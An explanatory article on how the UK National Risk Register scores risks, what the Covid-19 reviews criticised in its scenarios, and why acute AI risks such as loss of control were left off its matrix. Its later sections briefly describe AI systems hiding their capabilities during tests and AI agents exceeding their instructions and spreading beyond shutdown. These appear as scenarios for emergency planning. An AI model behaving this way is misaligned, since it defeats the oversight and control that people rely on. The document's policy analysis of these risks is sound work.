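# Likelihood-impact matrices in national risk registers and the assessment of advanced AI

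## How a national risk register scores a risk

A national risk register is a government's published list and assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face. Emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for. It is usually built around a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid that plots each risk by scores for how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The format suits floods, power cuts and outbreaks of animal disease, where assessors have past cases to count. They have far fewer for advanced AI, and in the 2020s several governments had to decide whether to put it on the grid, describe it somewhere else, or leave out the scores.

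The United Kingdom has published a national risk register since 2008. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work on civil emergencies, draws it from the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The *National Risk Register 2023* was the first edition to follow the NSRA's structure, content and method directly, leaving out only material that was too sensitive for national security or commercial reasons. It covers 89 risks under nine themes, from terrorism to plant disease. Officials finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, using 25,000 pieces of data and advice from hundreds of experts.

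The register is written for professionals: emergency planners, voluntary organisations, businesses that run critical infrastructure, and academics who might challenge the assessments. The general public gets its advice elsewhere. Local planners also work from the NSRA itself. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, and each writes a register for its own area. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same five likelihood bands as the national register. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) also follows a similar method, so the Cabinet Office's decisions about bands and scenarios affect other assessments as well as its own.

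The Cabinet Office aims for a set of risks that represents the wider landscape and lets planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. A hospital generator, for example, is useful whatever caused the blackout. The register is not a forecast or a complete list of dangers. It covers only acute risks, meaning discrete events that may require an emergency response, while a separate process covers slower pressures.

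### From scenario to score

Each risk has an owner, a department or other government body that assesses its likelihood and impact. The owner works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk once they have set aside highly unlikely variations. The scores apply only to that scenario. For example, British rivers flood often, but the summary matrix in the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives river flooding only a 1–5% chance over five years, because the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks.

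A risk's position on the matrix depends a good deal on where the owner draws the line between the worst plausible case and a variation too unlikely to count. The published method gives no numerical cut-off. A mild scenario will look more likely and less harmful than a severe one for the same hazard, so the choice of scenario affects the risk's position before anyone estimates likelihood or impact.

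Next the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within the assessment period, the fixed span over which the register judges likelihood. For non-malicious risks such as storms and industrial accidents the period is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks it is two years. The estimate is a percentage, which then becomes a score:

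- under 0.2% scores 1
- 0.2–1% scores 2
- 1–5% scores 3
- 5–25% scores 4
- over 25% scores 5

Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it, so a risk scored 3 is roughly five times as likely as a risk scored 2. The Cabinet Office explains that the top band starts at only 25% because everything in the NSRA is relatively unlikely.

In 2023 the Cabinet Office lengthened the assessment period for non-malicious risks to five years, because assessors could judge them with confidence further ahead, and kept two years for malicious risks. Its 2026 guide adds that malicious threats can change much more quickly. Both reasons concern how far ahead assessors can judge a risk, not how long the danger might last or how long a government would need to prepare for it.

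The owner scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. The scores reflect the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and focus on harm inside the UK even when the event happens abroad. The 2023 and 2025 editions print the same sample of the impact indicators.

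| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The threshold for deaths rises about fivefold from one band to the next, and the threshold for costs rises tenfold. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,100 people and one that kills a million both score 5. This hardly matters for most entries in the register, since a rail accident or a chemical fire will not come near the top of the scale. For the few risks that could go far past it, the score shows that the harm is very large but not how large.

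The seven scores are then combined into one, but the method chapters of 2023 and 2025 don't give the rule for doing so, and the choice of rule can make a large difference. A scenario that scores 5 for human welfare and 1 on each of the other six dimensions would get about 1.6 from a plain average, near the bottom of the grid, but 5 if the highest score were used. The Cabinet Office's 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which sounds closer to taking the highest score. This may be a change of method or only a clearer description of the old one.

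Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then review the owner's work. For the 2023 edition, they met in groups, some covering a theme such as cyber risk and others a type of impact. The Cabinet Office asks them to refine the information, identify areas of uncertainty, resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores, improve how owners communicate impact, and point out long-term trends. The list does not mention likelihood by name, although the first two tasks could include it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, an external review of the NSRA's methodology, identified active exploration of uncertainty and transparency about assumptions as common themes of good practice across different industries.

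The last step is to plot the risk on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The Cabinet Office groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores, so "cyber attacks on infrastructure" is one number on the summary matrix, although the register describes several attacks on different sectors. Some risks in the register are not plotted at all. The 2023 register has an entry for a conventional attack on the UK mainland, for example, but no number for it on the summary matrix.

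The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) kept these steps and bands, but owners now reassess risks as evidence arrives, in what the government calls a dynamic process. In the first round, only three of the changes the edition lists altered a score, each by one step. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July 2026, and its accompanying guide gives the same likelihood bands, two periods and seven dimensions. The list has grown to 95 risks, including linked scenarios. Owners must now also provide evidence of how slower pressures feed into the emergencies they assess.

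### Malicious risks and the words for probability

Attackers choose when to act, and a count of past attacks can mislead if they have since changed their plans or acquired better tools. Risk owners therefore score the likelihood of malicious risks differently from that of hazards such as storms. They weigh hostile actors' intent to attack against those actors' capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets. They assess all three using data and expert judgement, and express the result as a single percentage.

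The Cabinet Office publishes no formula for that step. A group with strong intent and little capability could get the same percentage as a capable group that has shown no interest in attacking, and the score alone would not show the difference. The two groups need different monitoring, because the first would become a greater threat if it acquired new tools, and the second if a political quarrel gave it a motive.

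The percentage must also match the vocabulary of British intelligence analysis. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for that work, maintains a yardstick that ties phrases to ranges of probability. "Remote chance" means 0–5%, "highly unlikely" 5–25%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "realistic probability" 40–50%. "Likely or probable" means 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%.

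The phrases correspond only loosely to the scores. Five of the seven phrases fall in the top band, over 25%. "Remote chance" covers scores 1, 2 and 3, so an analyst who reports only that phrase has not settled which of the three scores applies. Someone has to supply a more precise percentage, and evidence about attacks is likely to be thinnest at these low likelihoods.

The labels can also mislead readers who see them without the numbers. The Cabinet Office's 2026 guide describes a 5–25% chance of a pandemic as "high". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a trade press report on the same edition, gives the wording for a cyber attack in the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels are correct, because "high" compares the risk with the rest of the register, while "highly unlikely" describes the probability itself.

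Putting malicious and non-malicious risks on one grid is fairly recent. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) kept hazards and threats on separate matrices that readers could not compare directly. The common percentage scale made the comparison possible, though likelihoods are still assessed over different periods, either two years or five.

### A constant hazard over two years and over five

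Suppose that a scenario has the same chance *p* of occurring in every year, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance that it occurs at least once in *n* years is one minus the chance that it never does:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.99², or about 2.0%, and over five years it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Both results fall between 1% and 5%, so the scenario scores 3 whichever period applies. If the yearly chance is 1.1%, the five-year chance is about 5.4%, and the scenario scores 4. Few assessors could tell a yearly chance of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, but here the difference moves the risk one column to the right, into a band that is five times likelier on the register's scale.

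The same arithmetic turns each band into a yearly rate.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, malicious risk (two years) | Yearly chance, non-malicious risk (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.10% | Under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.10–0.50% | 0.04–0.20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.50–2.5% | 0.20–1.0% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13.4% | Over 5.6% |

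The two right-hand columns differ by a factor of about two and a half. A scenario with a yearly chance of 1.5% scores 3 if an attacker would cause it and 4 if an accident would, because attacks are assessed over two years, which gives a 3.0% chance, and accidents over five, which gives 7.3%. The Cabinet Office calls the scores comparable. This is true of the chance that something happens within its assessment period, but not of its yearly rate, so a cyber attack and an equipment failure that shut down the same power station equally often could get different likelihood scores.

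All this assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is a sound assumption for an earthquake over five years. A single yearly rate doesn't properly describe a danger that grows with a technology, so the assessor has to state both today's rate and how it will change.

### How the register shows uncertainty

Each likelihood and impact score has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis, and outside factors, such as global events, that could change the result. Each risk's own page shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the dot, like error bars. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, a page from the online register, has upper and lower bars for both likelihood and impact.

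The summary matrix leaves the lines out because it has room for little more than each risk's reference number. It is also the part of the register that people are most likely to reproduce. How much information is lost depends on the risk. One of the new entries in 2026 is a digital resilience failure, an accidental collapse of widely used computer systems like the global outage of July 2024. On the summary matrix it occupies one cell, with a score of 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the underlying assessment ranges from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. That range covers nine of the grid's 25 cells.

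Critics of risk matrices often say that they contain only point estimates, which are single numbers or scores for uncertain quantities. This is true of the UK register's summary grid but not of its individual pages, where lines show that some scores are much more certain than others. However, the method chapter does not define what the lines span. A line might mark a range that the risk's owner is 90% sure of, the spread of opinion among the reviewers, or the difference between milder and harsher versions of the scenario, and a reader would need to interpret each differently.

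Scores can also be unstable for familiar subjects. Water treatment is old and well understood, and the government has direct access to the people who run it. Yet the impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose from 1, the lowest score, in the 2025 edition to 5, the highest, in 2026. The Cabinet Office attributes the rise to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had anticipated.

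### Ordinary and deep uncertainty

Percentages and error bars work well when experts agree on how to estimate a likelihood but are unsure of its exact value. Suppose a river has flooded a town in ten of the past hundred years. Hydrologists do not know the true yearly chance of a flood, but they share a model for estimating it, which gives about 10%, plus or minus six percentage points at the 95% confidence level. They might still disagree about a number within that model. If the river and the climate stay roughly as they were, each further year of records will narrow the range.

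Deep uncertainty is a state in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Waiting for more records may not help, because the experts also disagree about which records are relevant. AI's capability trajectory, the path and speed at which AI systems gain abilities, is deeply uncertain. One forecaster extends the trend of recent years, another expects AI to accelerate the research that produces better AI, and a third expects shortages of electricity or computer chips to slow progress. One of them might put the chance of a particular disaster within five years below 0.2% and another above 25%, the two ends of the UK scale. An assessor could record the disagreement by drawing a line across all five columns, but would have no agreed basis for where to put the dot on it.

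## Pandemic influenza, Covid-19 and the criticism of single worst-case scenarios

Pandemics should suit a risk register much better than advanced AI does, because assessors have past pandemics to count and epidemiologists share models of how a respiratory virus spreads. The UK still built its plans around influenza and then faced a coronavirus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, published in July 2024, reconstructs what officials had scored and what followed from it.

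Pandemic flu was the government's top civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that gave the chance of a flu pandemic as 3% in any year, with 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst-case scenario. The 3% came from a simple count of three pandemics in the twentieth century.

Over five years, a yearly chance of 3% becomes 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which would score 4 on today's scale. But this estimate is based on only three events in a century. If pandemics arrive independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 per century. The five-year chance could then be anywhere from 3% to 35%, which includes scores of 3, 4 and 5.

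### The two disease scenarios

The classified assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 contained only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for an emerging infectious disease, meaning a new illness other than flu. Assessors assumed the emerging disease would stay far below the scale of a pandemic.

| Assessment | Flu: deaths | Flu: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
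|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The estimates in the 2017 public register were even more optimistic. It rated both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood but put deaths from an emerging disease at no more than 100, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords select committee on risk planning. By 18 November 2021, 166,730 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 recorded as a cause. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, gave the toll as about 211,000 in a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

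The health department took the low figures solely from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. The assessment required figures, but the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that it could not yet estimate likelihood or impact beyond saying that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls the reliance on SARS a significant error, because it implied that any disease other than flu would spread too poorly to cause a pandemic.

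The two scenarios also made different assumptions about the government's response. The flu scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The flu death toll was 4,100 times higher, partly because of these different assumptions. The assessments didn't cover a new disease that escaped contact tracing, or whether tracing could slow a pandemic.

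### What planners prepared for, and what they left out

Planning concentrated on coping with mass illness. The Inquiry found that officials treated the sickness and deaths in the flu scenario as more or less inevitable and gave little thought to stopping the spread. They did not build the capacity to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. A biosecurity expert told the Lords committee that the shortage of testing capacity led the government to stop community testing in March 2020.

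Preparation for even the smaller scenario was weaker than the UK-wide assessments indicated. Between 2008 and 2019, these assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan and received only interim documents from two health agencies, one dating from 2003. It is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed.

In 2016, some officials simulated a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. The lessons covered quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling. The 2019 assessment still estimated 200 deaths from an emerging disease.

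The reliance on a flu scenario explains only part of what went wrong, and it explains the missing test-and-trace system better than the shortage of hospital beds. Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a flu pandemic also held in 2016, showed that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe one. The country was therefore unready even for the emergency it had chosen to plan for, and better scenarios alone would not have produced more beds.

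Plotting a coronavirus pandemic separately on the matrix might not have helped much either. On the current scale it would have been in the top impact row with flu, and possibly in the same cell. Planners would have needed the written scenario to see that the two diseases called for different equipment and early decisions.

### What the reviews found

The Lords committee read a restricted version of the NSRA and concluded in December 2021 that the assessment was not rigorous enough to justify the government's confidence in it. Roger Hargreaves directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the NSRA. He told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on flu as the form a pandemic would take. Three current or former chief scientific advisers raised the case for using several scenarios to show how differently one risk could turn out.

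The Royal Academy of Engineering had reached a similar view in its review of the 2019 method, which it delivered to the government that September. It recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and challenged the assumption that a plan for the severe version of an emergency will cover the milder ones. The experience of Covid-19 supports that challenge, since contact tracing appeared in the smaller disease scenario but not in the larger one.

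The Inquiry listed five flaws in risk assessment. The first three were reliance on one scenario, neglect of prevention, and failure to consider how one emergency, or the response to it, can set off others. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, yet the assessments had scored a pandemic but not the damage that measures against it could do. The other two flaws were neglect of long-term risks and vulnerable people, and a weak connection between assessing a risk and building the means to deal with it.

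In the third recommendation of its first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said that the UK and devolved governments should move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including different versions of the same risk. The Inquiry said they should also consider prevention, combined emergencies, long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's capabilities.

All three reviews also advised officials to rely less on likelihood. The Lords committee noted that estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is wider than a whole band on the current scale. The Academy argued that impact and preparedness should drive decisions, and the Inquiry agreed. This advice is sensible, but the main error in the coronavirus case was in the estimated number of deaths. The 2017 register rated an emerging disease as likely as flu. The NSRA's entry threshold does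 not explain the omission either, because in 2014 and 2016 officials excluded only scenarios with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, and a coronavirus pandemic was surely more likely than that.

The committee also heard criticism of the impact scores. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, said that averaging the scores across the different kinds of harm did not produce a meaningful result. Later method chapters do not say how the scores are combined, but his evidence indicates that the assessment then in use averaged them.

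Another dispute was over how far ahead to assess risks. Hargreaves defended the two-year period then in force because assessors can say more about the near future. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser at the time, replied that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed that the NSRA also record each risk's velocity, meaning how quickly it could go from unlikely to likely.

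### Plotting preparedness instead of likelihood

The Academy's most radical proposal was to plot impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. Assessors would write several scenarios for a risk and estimate the harm if nobody acted to reduce it. They would then separately judge how prepared the country was for consequences that many emergencies share, such as casualties or power cuts, and for those specific to the risk. A risk would move across the matrix as the country's defences improved.

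This grid could have distinguished pandemic influenza from a coronavirus pandemic, provided someone had thought of the coronavirus scenario. Both would have scored high for impact, but the coronavirus should have scored lower for preparedness because nobody had a plan for a coronavirus outbreak on that scale. The Academy tried the approach in a workshop on flooding. It accepts that likelihood remains useful for frequent hazards and where a country cannot expand its response quickly. A government that ignored likelihood would struggle to decide which expensive, slow-to-build defences to pay for.

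### The government's defence

Officials had always described the scenarios as planning tools, not predictions. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government could plan for everything. She said the system used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and then relied on adapting them quickly. She added that several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff time than the secretariat had.

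In its January 2025 response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario. It still maintained that a plausible and challenging worst case is the right benchmark for generic capabilities, which can be used in many different emergencies. The Lords committee had also favoured general resilience over forecasting particular dangers, so the two sides were closer than the criticism suggests.

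The defence works for consequences that many causes share, but it is weaker where a danger needs its own countermeasure, such as a diagnostic test for a particular virus. People can also still treat a scenario as a forecast when it is called a planning tool. Dame Deirdre Hine warned of this in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu.

The Inquiry rejected some departments' argument that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It noted that SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect people and spread.

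### Changes to the NSRA since 2022

The UK Government accepted many of the Lords committee's recommendations, and the 2022 NSRA included more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. The Cabinet Office also removed chronic risks from that assessment, as the Academy had recommended. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, appeared on the 2020 matrix but is now handled through a separate process for chronic risks. The removal of chronic risks later affected where AI would appear.

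The 2023 register introduced a five-year assessment period for non-malicious risks, which was partly a return to older practice. Until 2019 the government produced two assessments, one covering domestic emergencies over the next five years and the other covering wider threats to national security over the next 20. It merged them that year. The NSRA now covers the next two to five years, and the government considers longer-term dangers mainly through its work on chronic risks.

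Officials now update their risk assessments several times a year, which partly answers the complaint about velocity. The 2025 register was the first shaped by this continuous reassessment. But more frequent updates help only if someone notices a change in time to act on it, and the government took years to build some of the defences that Covid-19 required.

Progress on multiple scenarios is harder to see from outside. In its January 2025 response, the government said that Cabinet Office guidance already requires departments to consider several scenarios when they assess impact, and that the NSRA lists variations separately if they need very different plans. It promised to make the alternatives more prominent. In a July 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) left the question of how to do so to a review of the NSRA's method, due to begin late that year. It had also started work with the Academy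 on a pilot of the preparedness approach, having promised to carry out the pilot by 2026. The 2026 register still used the likelihood-impact matrix.

### Which lessons apply to advanced AI

Assessors could easily repeat the SARS mistake with AI. If they based a scenario on the incidents seen so far, they could set the impact far too low, as the health department did when it took its figures from an outbreak that contact tracing had contained. They would also need to state what response they had assumed, because a loss-of-control scenario in which engineers shut the system down within an hour belongs in a different row from one in which they cannot. And if a single scenario represented all AI risks, departments might assume that the others were covered.

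Other lessons depend on evidence that is not available for AI. Three pandemics in a century were enough for a rough estimate of likelihood, but loss of control of AI has not yet caused a national emergency. Several years without one would be weak evidence about the following year, because AI systems keep gaining new abilities. The Inquiry could also cite SARS and MERS when it called a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The case for preparing for loss of control must rest instead on tests of current systems and arguments about future ones, which experts weigh very differently.

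It is also harder to know when a set of AI scenarios is complete. Disease planners can work through the routes of transmission (respiratory, oral, blood and sexual, contact, and vectors such as mosquitoes), and the health department is writing response plans for each. AI assessors have no agreed list of that kind.

The preparedness matrix does not need a likelihood for AI risks, but it does require assessors to know which defences work. They could check whether hospitals would keep running if an AI system caused a blackout. But regaining control of the system itself is partly an unsolved technical problem, so a preparedness score for that would be about as uncertain as the likelihood it replaced.

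## The UK registers of 2023 and 2025 and the decision to leave AI off the matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) lists 89 risks, but none is an AI risk, so AI has no scenario, score or cell on the matrix. The register does mention AI in a sentence of the foreword, in a short passage on chronic risks, and in a box two pages later. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that this was the first edition to feature AI.

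Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI bring opportunities and "a number of risks". In the passage on chronic risks, the government describes AI as a risk it is examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". For example, AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation or, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness.

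Neither example looks much like an emergency. A country loses competitiveness over years, and emergency services can do nothing about it. The warning may be about adopting AI too slowly or regulating it badly, in which case the danger comes from policy rather than from AI. The government said that some implications of AI are acute but gave no clearly acute example.

The box is mainly about government programmes. It covers a taskforce on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI systems), plans for the first global summit on AI safety, the national AI strategy of 2021, and a 2023 white paper that promised a central team to monitor AI risks. On the dangers, it mentions only "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about AI's transformative impact. It gives no figures, unlike the neighbouring boxes on other chronic risks, which cite 1.2°C of warming for climate change, 7,600 British deaths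 a year for antimicrobial resistance, and at least £37 billion a year for organised crime.

The box on AI cites the 2023 white paper, so officials must have written it after they finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022. They probably added it to the public document rather than summarising classified work on AI. The register leaves out some sensitive material, so the Cabinet Office may have withheld a classified AI scenario, but the text contains no sign of this.

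### Applying the definitions to AI

The UK government defines acute risks as "discrete events requiring an emergency response", though elsewhere it says only that they "may require" one. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. They usually develop over a longer period, "but not always", and governments deal with them mainly by changing strategy, operations or policy.

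AI as a whole cannot meet either definition, because it is a technology rather than an event or a pressure. The definitions have to be applied to particular harms from AI, just as they would be applied to a national blackout rather than to electricity, and the results differ from harm to harm.

| Harm | Form | Onset | Main response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost economic competitiveness | Continuous pressure | Years | Policy | Chronic |
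| Misinformation and disinformation | Mostly continuous | Usually gradual, sometimes hours | Mostly policy | Mostly chronic |
| Fraud using deepfakes | Many small crimes | Gradual | Policing and regulation | Chronic |
| Cyber attack carried out with AI | Discrete event | Minutes to days | Emergency | Acute |
| Gradual loss of control | Continuous pressure | Years | Policy | Chronic |
| Sudden loss of control | Discrete event | Hours or days | Emergency | Acute |

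Misinformation is the hardest case to classify. Most of it is a steady nuisance, but a false evacuation notice during a flood could endanger people within the hour. An emergency planner would probably treat the notice as a complication of the flood, which is already in the register.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control, could be acute or chronic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the sudden and gradual forms as separate risks. In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library made a related distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In the active form,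 AI systems undermine control, for example by hiding their capabilities during tests.

The distinction by speed doesn't exactly match the distinction by cause. An AI system could undermine its overseers over many months, and a system that people had trusted too much could fail in an afternoon. Speed matters more than cause for the register. If a society gradually handed over too many decisions to AI, nobody could name the day it had gone too far, so there would be no obvious moment to call an emergency meeting.

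A sudden loss of control meets every part of the definition of an acute risk. For example, AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, could exceed their instructions on one company's network and spread to others, with the operators unable to shut them down. Such an event would have a beginning, develop within hours or days, and require a response before the damage grew.

In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that officials were developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Government would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned on the same day that such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the major incidents governments are designed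 to handle. Under the 2023 definition, a risk that needs its own emergency response plan is acute.

An acute risk can still be too remote to include in the register. In *Climate Change*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) described the register's contents as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". Taken literally, this would exclude most of the register, including a civil nuclear accident, which is on the 2023 matrix with a likelihood below 0.2%. The register does have a time limit, however, and in 2022 officials could reasonably have thought that no AI system would be capable of escaping control by 2027. They did not give this as a reason for leaving AI off the matrix, and it would have concerned likelihood, which is not part of the definition of an acute risk.

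China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This is much less than a scored assessment, but it requires emergency planners to watch for AI incidents.

### What planners get from an acute entry

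An acute risk gets a scenario, an owner and a published entry that describes the capabilities responders may need and what recovery would involve. It also reaches the local resilience forums, which decide which dangers matter most in their areas.

Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, reported the pandemic entry's main figures: half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment, and up to 840,000 die. A hospital manager can use these figures to estimate bed demand and staff absences, and can dispute them. The same manager would learn from the AI passage only that the technology might spread misinformation or make the country less competitive.

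The register provides no scenario, owner or response requirements for chronic risks, but the government was assessing AI separately. Lord Vallance, a minister and former chief scientific adviser, said that the science department had set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 (Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This team of policymakers and AI experts maintains a separate AI Risk Register. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the AI register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

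Including a danger in a specialist register does not ensure that the wider emergency system prepares for it. In February 2026 an MP or peer asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control of AI across government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied by describing research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and a fund of up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. The reply did not mention an emergency plan or a coordinating body. It may have left these out because it was short, but seven months later Narayan still described work on incident response as "first steps".

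An entry on the matrix would not have fixed this by itself, as pandemic flu had shown. Hospitals also do not need an AI scenario to prepare for a blackout that an AI system might cause.

The omission matters more for measures that only an AI incident would require. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the UK government, investigates what those might be. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, it recommends a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, clear procedures for escalating a warning, and containment measures that work quickly. Planning for a blackout would produce none of these, and planning for an ordinary cyber attack would produce only some of them. For example, engineers may know how to isolate an infected network without knowing who has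 the authority to suspend a commercial AI model that thousands of organisations use.

### "Officially classed" as chronic

Several news outlets gave AI a firmer label than the government had. OODA Loop reported that the UK had "officially classed" AI as a security threat, and that the register described it as a chronic risk rather than an acute one such as a terrorist attack. Digital Watch was blunter in its headline, *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report* presented the general definition of chronic risks as a finding about AI. Tech Monitor kept the original wording, "spanning chronic and acute".

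Owen reported almost the opposite in Civil Service World, writing that the government had "dropped" AI from the register along with climate change and other chronic risks. The document's layout helps explain why journalists disagreed about whether the government had just added AI or just removed it. AI had one of the boxes that the UK government introduced as examples of chronic risks "previously found" in the register, although Tech Monitor reported that AI had never featured there before.

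The press had some reason to call AI a chronic risk, since the AI box was in a list of chronic risks. But the only sentence that directly addresses the classification describes AI as both acute and chronic, and the reports that left out "acute" changed its meaning. Ministers eventually left it out too. In February 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI "as a chronic risk", and the Cabinet Office's 2026 guide uses AI as an example of a chronic risk.

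Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained on the day of publication that AI was "barely mentioned" in the register and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a subcommittee of the National Security Council to deal with AI. By July 2026 he was Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and announced the next edition in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

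### The missing acute risks

The most specific criticism came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent British think tank that works on extreme risks. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* welcomed the greater openness and the longer assessment period, then listed ten areas for improvement, starting with AI. CLTR objected that the register left AI out of the acute risks even though the government had acknowledged that its effects could be acute, and pointed out that AI could make accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse.

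CLTR thought AI belonged among chronic risks as well as acute ones. Commenting on the launch in Security World Market's *UK to raise security resilience with new national risk register*, CLTR's head of risk management policy, James Ginns, looked forward to helping the government assess chronic risks, "especially in AI and biosecurity". The think tank wanted the chronic assessment to look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks. It also wanted assessors to judge how well existing defences would work against each acute risk and how fast the risk could develop, which would be particularly useful for AI.

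CLTR's examples all concerned AI aggravating emergencies that already had entries in the register or could easily be added to an existing one. The government could have met much of the criticism by adding a paragraph on AI to its cyber and accident scenarios. The register would still have had nothing on loss of control, which CLTR did not mention in its response.

The government said it left chronic risks out to keep the register usable. Emergency planners need to know what might happen and what they would have to do, and a county's fire service can do little about antimicrobial resistance or national competitiveness. The government also thought chronic risks needed a separate process. Both are sensible reasons for dividing the register, but neither justifies leaving out the acute AI risks, which CLTR had asked for. A scenario in which AI agents disable a payment system would be as usable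 as the existing scenario in which a bank's technology fails.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 edition explains why the acute AI risks are missing. Timing may be part of the reason, since officials completed the 2022 assessment at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT and before AI safety became a prominent political issue in Britain. They may also have believed that existing entries covered the likely consequences, as the blackout scenario does reasonably well for blackouts caused by AI.

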